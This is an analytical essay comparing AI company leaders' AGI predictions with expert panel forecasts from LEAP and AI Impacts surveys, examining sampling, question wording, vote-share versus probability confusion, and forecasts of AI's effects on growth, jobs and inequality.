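
### Why weighting does not recover the missing views

Top-lab employees had a low response rate, so the organisers gave them more weight, which raised their share of the expert sample from 8% to 16%. But weighting cannot correct for opinions the organisers did not measure.

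Suppose half of the invited lab employees are optimists who expect an AI model to score 60% on some test, and half are sceptics who expect 20%. Their true average is 40%. If 2% of the optimists and 6% of the sceptics reply, the average reply is:

(2 × 60% + 6 × 20%) ÷ 8 = 30%

Doubling everyone's weight leaves this figure at 30%. The error could also go the other way, because enthusiasts may be more willing to answer surveys about AI.

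An error of this kind would hardly affect LEAP's overall results. If lab employees count for 18% of the expert average, an error of ten points in their forecasts moves it by 1.8 points. But the same error could be misleading if the data are used to describe lab employees themselves. The organisers used unweighted answers for the 408 comparisons between fields, so they did not correct those for the shortage of lab employees.

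### What the leaders predicted

The table compares public predictions that Murphy and colleagues collected with the closest expert forecasts from LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute published the AGI and Level 10 figures, which come from the eighth wave in spring 2026. The jobs figures date from 2025.

| Leader and date | Prediction | Closest LEAP forecast by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century |
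| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century |
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI almost certainly smarter than all humans combined by 2030 | AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century |
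| Musk, August 2025 | Agreed with a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 | 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, August 2025 | AGI perhaps in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AI's effect ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution's | 11% chance that AI reaches Level 10 on Silver's scale by 2040 |

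In March 2025 Anthropic also made a formal prediction as a company, telling the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It expected this AI to match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official AGI timeline, and explains why its author doubts the date.

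The experts and Altman differ by much more than their dates alone show. The experts' medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, times a 25% chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2039). Altman's "probably" implies a chance of more than 50% by January 2029, ten years sooner.

Other AI researchers have given dates similar to the panel's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI scientists, whose median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047. The questions differed, but the panel's late date does not seem to be due only to its economists and policy researchers.

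The leaders also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but Hassabis's prediction of five to ten years from August 2025 means 2030 to 2035. His later date is closer to the year by which the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance than to Amodei's prediction. The four leaders are known for bold public statements, so they may not be typical of everyone who runs a frontier company.

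The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, but one in ten experts gave about 45% or more. Some panelists may therefore hold views much closer to company leaders' than to the median expert's.

### Where the comparison is loose

Murphy and colleagues accept that they cannot compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. Altman did not define AGI when he made his prediction, and people don't agree on how to measure the combined intelligence of all humans. Some claims have no date. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has said superintelligence is "in sight", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

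LEAP's AGI question requires the system to be on sale and a majority of the panel to recognise it as AGI. A company leader could announce AGI when a model in the laboratory meets a looser standard. Commercial release and general recognition might reasonably add a few years, but not obviously 20.

The original LEAP report wrongly compared the leaders' predictions with its 23% figure for the rapid-progress scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute has since reworded that figure as the expected share of panelists who would choose the scenario. Someone would answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, but also if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The answer is therefore not a probability that can be compared with Musk's near-certainty.

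The jobs forecasts are also hard to compare directly, because LEAP asked about the total change in white-collar employment, whatever its cause, while Amodei was talking about unemployment in the whole economy. The median forecast was growth of 2%, well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend, and a quarter of experts expected a fall of 4% or more. Still, none of these forecasts is close to Musk's suggestion that all jobs would disappear by 2030.

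Forecasts about mathematics are even harder to compare. Amodei predicted a model with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this implies that AI would solve a Millennium problem. Excellent human mathematicians have failed to solve most of these problems. Hassabis's claim that AI will be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution probably corresponds to Level 10 on Silver's scale, which is roughly logarithmic, because the panel's materials put the Industrial Revolution at Level 9. But Hassabis did not give a year by which AI would have this effect, while LEAP asked about 2040.

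The direction of the gap is clear on most of these questions, but its size depends heavily on what the leaders meant.

### Private information

Some panelists skipped questions because they had inside information, so people in the field do know relevant things they cannot share. But seeing the next model early puts someone only months ahead, and Amodei's date and the panel's are more than 20 years apart. Private information could explain most of that gap only if it changed someone's view of AI's long-term progress, for instance by showing that AI was already greatly speeding up AI research.

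If such information were the main cause, staff who had seen the same results should share their leaders' expectations. LEAP included too few staff from frontier companies to test this properly.

Leaders also reveal some of what they know, which affects outsiders' forecasts. Experts who thought AI likely to help solve a Millennium problem most often cited the same statement by Hassabis that had influenced Mayland. One panelist quoted a press report that a team of 20 people had spent three years on the problem. Experts with low forecasts mostly didn't mention Hassabis's statement, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One preferred the opinion of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

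The panel may be wrong when it disagrees with company leaders. 80,000 Hours notes that AI scientists' past estimates have tended to be too pessimistic about progress, and in the XPT both experts and superforecasters underestimated it.

### Commercial incentives

Leaders' public predictions can help a company raise money and recruit, but anonymous survey answers can't, so incentives would distort leaders' predictions more than staff forecasts. This could explain the pattern in LEAP, but so could a real difference of opinion between leaders and staff, or a sample with too few staff from frontier companies to show that they agree with their leaders.

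Amodei's warning about unemployment may be bad advertising, because it could encourage governments to regulate his company, although he is also telling investors that the product will be powerful. Gizmodo reports that Meta has a division and a multibillion-dollar budget devoted to superintelligence. Such spending suggests that leaders take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but it is weak evidence of when they expect it, because a company might sensibly spend billions on a 10% chance of an enormous profit.

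Some panelists doubted leaders' forecasts for reasons unrelated to motives. One recalled that Musk's promises about self-driving cars had repeatedly proved too optimistic. Another called Amodei's prediction that AI would soon do 90% of coding a "fantastic dud". A third argued that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. If so, leaders could sincerely overestimate how quickly AI will replace workers, because they know much less about most jobs than they do about AI.

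Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as free from the potentially distorting financial incentives behind industry leaders' public statements. This is mostly fair, since the panel pays for accuracy and a single anonymous answer doesn't affect a company's share price. However, some panelists work for these companies, and people can come to believe what suits them even when their answers are anonymous.

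### Selection into the job

Founders should be more likely than staff to have chosen these jobs because they expect powerful AI soon, since staff may join for the salary or the technical problems. Unlike the incentives explanation, this one implies that leaders mean what they say and would give similar dates in an anonymous survey.

LEAP's industry respondents and academics make similar forecasts, which suggests that people who expect fast progress are not much more likely to join the AI industry as a whole. This doesn't show whether the same is true of staff or leaders at frontier companies. A good test would compare people's forecasts before and after they joined a frontier company. If selection were the main reason they expect fast progress, they would have expected it before they joined. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could eventually provide some evidence if enough panelists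 change jobs.

### The most likely date and the median

Some leaders may also be giving the single most likely date for AGI, while LEAP's headline figure is the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. When something could happen soon but might take many decades, the most likely date comes well before the median.

LEAP's own figures show how large this difference can be. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come within 13 years of 2026, a 50% chance within 24 years and a 75% chance within 39 years. A lognormal distribution, a standard curve with a long tail of late dates, fits these figures well if its spread, σ, is about 0.81. The most likely waiting time is then the median multiplied by e^(−σ²):

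24 × e^(−0.66) ≈ 12 years

Someone with the median expert's beliefs could therefore call 2038 the most likely year for AGI and still give 2050 as the median.

Suppose that Anthropic's prediction of early 2027, made two years earlier, was its most likely date, and that its uncertainty had the same shape. Its median would then be about 2 ÷ 0.52 = 3.9 years after the prediction, in early 2029. The gap is still large whether we compare the most likely dates (2027 and 2038) or the medians (2029 and 2050).

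On the same assumptions, Anthropic would have thought there was only about a 20% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, which is hard to reconcile with telling the government that it expected such systems by then. A much wider spread would bring its median closer to the panel's but would lower the chance by 2027 even further. The explanation fits Altman and Musk even less well, because "probably" and "almost 100%" describe how likely something is to happen by a date, not which date is most likely.

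## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

The mistaken comparison between LEAP's experts and company leaders came from the panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has deliberately studied the effects of wording. In its surveys of AI researchers, answers to two similar questions about when machines will outperform people have differed by more than 50 years.

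### Three scenarios for 2030

Murphy and colleagues gave LEAP's panelists descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good PhD student and can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting, and it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In some modern homes, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.
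- **Moderate progress:** Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* covers a later study that used the same label. There it meant AI that can run semi-autonomous research labs, write high-quality novels and complete complex projects under supervision.
- **Rapid progress:** AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

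The descriptions covered what AI could do, regardless of how many people used it. A system counted only if it cost no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same amount of time. In most cases, it also had to be at least as reliable as that professional.

LEAP asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It did not ask how likely each scenario was, although the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the experts' average answers as probabilities. Those averages were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate.

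### Worlds slower than "slow"

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in November 2025 that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. Someone who expects AI to stagnate must still choose "slow" because it is the closest option. The 28% therefore includes forecasts ranging from no progress to the abilities listed above. A co-author of the LEAP report, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that "best match" has this meaning and promised to say so when presenting the results.

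Bouchard's larger worry was anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards whatever they have just seen. If LEAP calls a demanding scenario "slow", panelists may treat it as the least that could happen and expect more progress than they otherwise would.

To show how demanding the scenario was, Bouchard cited forecasts about household robots in a comment on an article by titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley expected one around 2035. This evidence is fairly weak, because a robot that loads a dishwasher slowly, with help, is much less capable than a general household robot. LEAP also told panelists to judge the overall fit, since some abilities might advance faster than others.

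However, readers interpreted the descriptions differently. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000, while some panelists thought AI already had them. In 2030, two panelists could agree on every fact about AI and still vote for different scenarios.

LEAP's data can't show whether anchoring affected the answers, because all the panelists saw the same three scenarios. A fair test would give a random half of them a fourth scenario with little or no progress. The report's author replied that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that LEAP was running other tests of wording. The author also saw LEAP as a collection of questions with different strengths, and would not use this question to judge extreme possibilities.

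### A share of votes is not a probability

The criticism from titotal applies even if the three scenarios are good. If everyone expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote, the candidate may be almost certain to win the election, so it would be wrong to report a 52% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist is 90% sure that the moderate scenario will narrowly win the panel's vote with 52%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will narrowly lose with 44%. The expected share is:

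0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 44% = 51.2%

The panelist should answer about 51%. Anyone who reads that as a probability will think the panelist is almost undecided.

For an unlikely scenario, the error can go the other way. Suppose another panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway, because experts disagree about how impressive AI is. The expected share is then:

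0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes the average, 35%, the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%, because the panelist thinks that share is by far the most likely result. So a panelist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress could sensibly answer 35% or 20%, depending on a scoring rule that few people would think about during a survey.

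The LEAP report mixed up three questions. Its main text gave the probability of rapid progress, while a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose it. As titotal points out, if the researchers confused these questions, many panelists probably did too. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered the question, later said he had misread it.

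### Why LEAP asks panelists about one another

The institute asked a question that a panel would later settle by vote, because no outside measurement can show whether progress was moderate or rapid. A vote produces a number, so the institute can pay participants for accurate forecasts and compare the groups' records. Reciprocal scoring in the XPT served much the same purpose.

Karger also argued that the institute trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. He imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. The researchers learn nothing from Bob's own vote, but he may still know something useful about what the other experts will say.

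However, a single question can't separate what people think about AI from what they think about the panel. Suppose two panelists both predict that 50% of the panel will choose "rapid". One thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it comes. The other, who may disagree completely with the first about AI, has no confidence in the panel and expects half of it to choose "rapid" whatever happens.

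titotal suggests separating these views by asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice. LEAP could also ask what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The institute could score the forecasts about the vote and use panelists' own probabilities to learn what they believe. This would lengthen the survey, but answers to the right question seem more useful, even unscored, than scored answers to a question that people misread. LEAP's later question about AGI partly does this, since panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree that AGI existed.

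The institute had corrected its report and announcement by early December 2025. Karger said the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which was based on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, but noted that only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole. The institute had also cited this result twice in its announcement.

### What remains of the 23% figure

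We can still use the figure to estimate the probability of rapid progress, but only with assumptions about how the panel will vote. If a share *a* of panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and a share *b* would choose it otherwise, a predicted share of 23% implies a probability of (23% − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*). The table applies this formula to several possible votes.

| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
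|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

The original wording was correct only if panelists expected near-perfect agreement in 2030, if their errors happened to cancel, or if they had all misread the question and given their own probabilities. The winner of a three-way vote needs more than a third of the votes, so someone who predicts a 23% share for "rapid" can give it at most a 69% chance of winning (23 ÷ 33.3 = 0.69). A prediction of 23% therefore rules out only that the person is confident of rapid progress.

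The average expert expected "rapid" to be a minority choice, which is informative if most panelists understood the question. Comparisons between groups are a little safer because everyone read the same text, but the gap between the public's 26% and the experts' 23% is small enough that it could exist because one group misread the question more often.

### Every task or every occupation

LEAP gave everyone the same version of its question, whereas AI Impacts varies its questions to see how much the wording matters. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes to researchers who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the software randomly assigns people to different versions of a question. The groups should therefore hold similar opinions, so any large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

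AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at frontier AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its invitation list.

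Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when full automation of labour would arrive, meaning that people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The table gives the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each. The full-automation figures for 2016 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from Sarma and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the dates.

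| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(An earlier summary by AI Impacts gives 2060 for the first date in the 2022 row.)

Machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together. The gap has shrunk since 2022, but only because both dates are now nearer. In 2024, researchers still expected to wait about four times as long for every occupation to be automated as for every task. The wording also affects how quickly opinion seems to be changing. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for tasks moved five years earlier, while the date for occupations moved 18 years earlier.

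In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after a series of questions on particular jobs, and thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

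People may also have taken full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers, although the definition requires only that the machines could be built. Sarma and colleagues read it this way in their review of AGI forecasts, where they say the estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists in AI forecasting read the question this way, many busy survey respondents probably did too.

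Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Most had spent their careers on narrower problems, such as computer vision, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. The 2022 survey supports this view. Respondents predicted that AI would first be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had already beaten a former champion in 2019. They also expected five other milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey ended.

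Alexander also compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 milestones. Over those six years, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always said a milestone was the same number of years away. Many of them may therefore have picked a reasonable-seeming number of years to express how hard a task sounded. A small change of wording could easily affect such an answer.

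### Fixing the year or the probability

AI Impacts also varies whether it asks respondents for years or for probabilities. In 2023, half of them gave the number of years until they thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. People with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve of probability over time either way.

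The two methods can give different forecasts. Alexander gives an example from 2016 about AI that classifies images. Researchers asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% answered 2020, but those asked for the chance by 2026 answered 50%. Changing the method therefore moved the date for a 50% chance by six years, on a task that respondents thought was less than a decade away.

For more distant events, a small difference in probability can move the forecast date by several years. Few people can distinguish a 40% chance from a 50% chance of something they have never seen. Suppose the chance of some advance is the same in every year until it happens. If someone gives it a 50% chance within 20 years, the halfway date is 20 years away. If a slightly different question leads the same person to say 40%, the halfway date is 20 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.6) ≈ 27 years away.

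AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, whichever version of the question they answered, and averages the curves. Its headline date of 2047 from the 2023 survey therefore depends partly on having given each version to half the sample. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, also combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single year does, but combining the questions makes sense only if they describe the same event. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that this was an improvement.

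### Percentages and odds

Wording can have an even larger effect on estimates of very small risks. The public's median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 came from a question that asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked other people for odds in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. This second group's median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The examples may have helped people think about small chances, or may simply have suggested a small answer.

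AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its estimates of extinction risk. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would presumably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. The researchers who had thought most about advanced AI also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. These are good arguments about people who already have an estimate in mind, but weak ones about people who form an estimate only when they see the answer box.

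AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways. One question was general, one covered only disasters caused by a failure to control AI, and one covered only the next 100 years. Neither of the narrower risks can be greater than the general one, yet in 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for one of the narrower ones. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. These differences are small compared with the 56-year gap in dates, but they determine whether a newspaper can accurately report that most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

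### Wording compared with differences between groups

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, forecasts from the same population of researchers differed by 56 years between two questions. That gap is much larger than the 14 years between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT, or the roughly 23 years between LEAP's experts and Anthropic.

Comparisons within a survey can still be useful. When superforecasters and experts answer the same question, an odd phrase will often shift both groups' forecasts in the same direction and leave much of the difference between them intact. Wording is a bigger problem when people compare dates from separate surveys.

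For example, AI Impacts' researchers gave 2042 for machines that can do every task, while LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's question leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier, but requires a product on sale, which should make it later. Because the questions differ in these ways, the eight-year gap isn't evidence that AI Impacts' researchers expect faster progress than LEAP's experts do.

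## Forecasts of what AI will do to the economy

A forecast of economic growth depends on judgments about how capable AI will become and how AI that capable would affect the economy. Two people who both expect 2.5% annual growth may disagree about both. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for both judgments, which let the researchers test where disagreement about the economy comes from. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

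The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI-industry employees, 25 AI-policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the industry employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 AI specialists. The industry employees worked for companies that build or apply frontier models, so the study has no separate forecast from staff at the companies that build them.

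About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers had invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of the 69 economists who took part came from that group. Those who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from experienced and North American economists. Participants earned an hourly rate or a flat fee, and could win prizes for good explanations but not for accuracy.

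### How conditional forecasts combine

The study used LEAP's three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Participants gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice among an imagined panel of experts. This avoided LEAP's confusion between a share of votes and a probability. However, participants also saw the average answers to LEAP's original question (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), which may have influenced their own answers.

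Participants then forecast growth, productivity, employment and inequality, first overall and then assuming each scenario in turn. A forecast that assumes something else has happened is a conditional forecast. A person's overall forecast should be the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each scenario. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters:

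| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.8% |

If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress in AI's capabilities, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap between their forecasts. If B instead accepted A's view of AI's economic effects but kept the 10% chance of rapid progress, B's forecast would fall to 2.6% and the gap would widen. A and B therefore disagree mainly about AI's capabilities.

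An overall forecast must lie between the lowest and highest of the three conditional forecasts behind it. The researchers gave the experts and superforecasters, but not the public, a chance to correct answers that broke this rule, then discarded any that still did. Only 261 of the 401 members of the public had usable growth forecasts for both 2030 and 2050. Many people evidently find conditional forecasts hard, or answer the questions one at a time without comparing them.

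### Growth forecasts

The groups had similar views of AI's capabilities. The table shows the average probability each gave to the three scenarios.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The next table gives median forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), after inflation. Each forecast is an average over the five years to the start of 2030 or 2050. Growth averaged 2.4% over the five years before the survey.

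| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts for 2030 are nearly identical and close to recent growth. They are still fairly optimistic compared with government and private forecasts, since eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues collected were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

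The economists' forecasts are also consistent with each other. They expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so the weighted average is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast.

Under rapid AI progress, AI specialists' median forecast for economic growth was the same as the superforecasters' for 2030 but well above every other group's for 2050. A quarter of the specialists expected growth of 10% or more in 2050. The size of the specialists' lead is uncertain because there were only 47 usable answers, but LEAP found much the same in a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. In that survey, the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 6.0% among 126 AI specialists, 5.5% among computer scientists, 4.0% among economists and 3.4% among superforecasters.

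An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Under the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, the US economy would be about 25% larger by 2050 than under their overall forecast. But no group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

The dates partly explain the modest 2030 figures. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years before the start of that year. Someone could expect such AI to have an enormous effect and still forecast 3.3% growth, because most of the effect would come later. The 2050 forecasts are therefore a better guide to what people think very capable AI would do.

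### Jobs and inequality

Economists expected rapid progress to bring larger changes in who works and how wealth is distributed. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050. Total factor productivity measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and the labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

| US measure | Latest figure shown | Overall | If slow | If rapid |
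|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of business output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,600 | $93,200 | $91,900 | $100,000 |

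These changes are large but have precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study of the same name, notes that the richest 10% last held 80% of US wealth in 1939. Fewer than 60% of adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. They take the 4.2-percentage-point difference between the labour force participation rates forecast under slow and rapid progress and apply it to 270 million people, which gives about 11 million. This figure includes people who stop working by choice, so "jobs lost" describes it only loosely. One economist thought AI might make people rich enough to prefer leisure. The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the economists, whose median forecast for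 participation under rapid progress was 58% before weighting and 55% after.

AI specialists forecast the highest growth but were more pessimistic about how people would share the gains. Under rapid progress, they expected that in 2050 unemployment would be about 8%, the workers' share would be 40% and median household income would be $95,000, which is $5,000 below the economists' figure. Even so, their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 under rapid progress was 7%, well below the 10–20% that Amodei has said is possible.

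### Capabilities or effects?

Tom Cunningham, in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), argued that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will be. Published estimates give some support to this view. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Anton Korinek has described a future in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Acemoglu assumes AI that can do a limited set of tasks and Korinek assumes AI that can do nearly all tasks, so each might accept much of the other's economics.

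Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the people they surveyed. Like LEAP, they divided the variance of the economists' combined forecast into individual uncertainty and disagreement. They then split the disagreement into disagreement about effects, where economists give different forecasts for the same scenario, and disagreement about capabilities, where they differ on how likely rapid progress is.

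| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Top 10%'s wealth, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Top 10%'s wealth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. Nearly all of the disagreement is about effects rather than capabilities. The same is true of the other groups. For the imaginary forecasters A and B, by contrast, capabilities account for 11% of the variance and effects for 3%, so the method can detect the pattern Cunningham described when it is present.

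Capabilities account for so little of the variance mainly because economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. With an effect of that size, two economists who give rapid progress a 20% and a 7% chance will have overall forecasts only about 0.13 points apart. If the economists had disagreed as much as possible, 14% of them would have been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it would not happen. With the same growth forecasts, capabilities would still have accounted for only 5.1% of the variance, less than a third of the share for effects.

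The calculation understates disagreement about capabilities in one way, because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, which a quarter of them put at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. The calculation counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. The error is probably modest, since moving from a 17% to a 60% chance of slow progress lowers an overall growth forecast by about 0.3 percentage points, while the middle half of economists' forecasts spans a full point. Variance depends on squared distances, so this is roughly a tenth of the disagreement.

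Two simpler comparisons point the same way. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance expected overall growth of 2.6% to 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest, and the two sets of answers overlapped a lot. In LEAP's version of the survey, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. (For 2050 it was half a point higher.)

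The study and Cunningham may both be right, but about different groups of people. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may leave out the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations of AI. Economists who broadly agree about AI can only disagree about its effects, but an economist and the head of an AI company may also disagree about AI itself.

### Why capable AI might change growth slowly

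The economists' most common explanation for modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The survey's own figures show how slow some participants expected adoption to be. Even with rapid progress, the median superforecaster expected generative AI to assist only 15% of US work hours in 2030 and 33% in 2050. Economists expected 24% and 62%. (LEAP's experts had expected 18% in 2030 without assuming rapid progress.)

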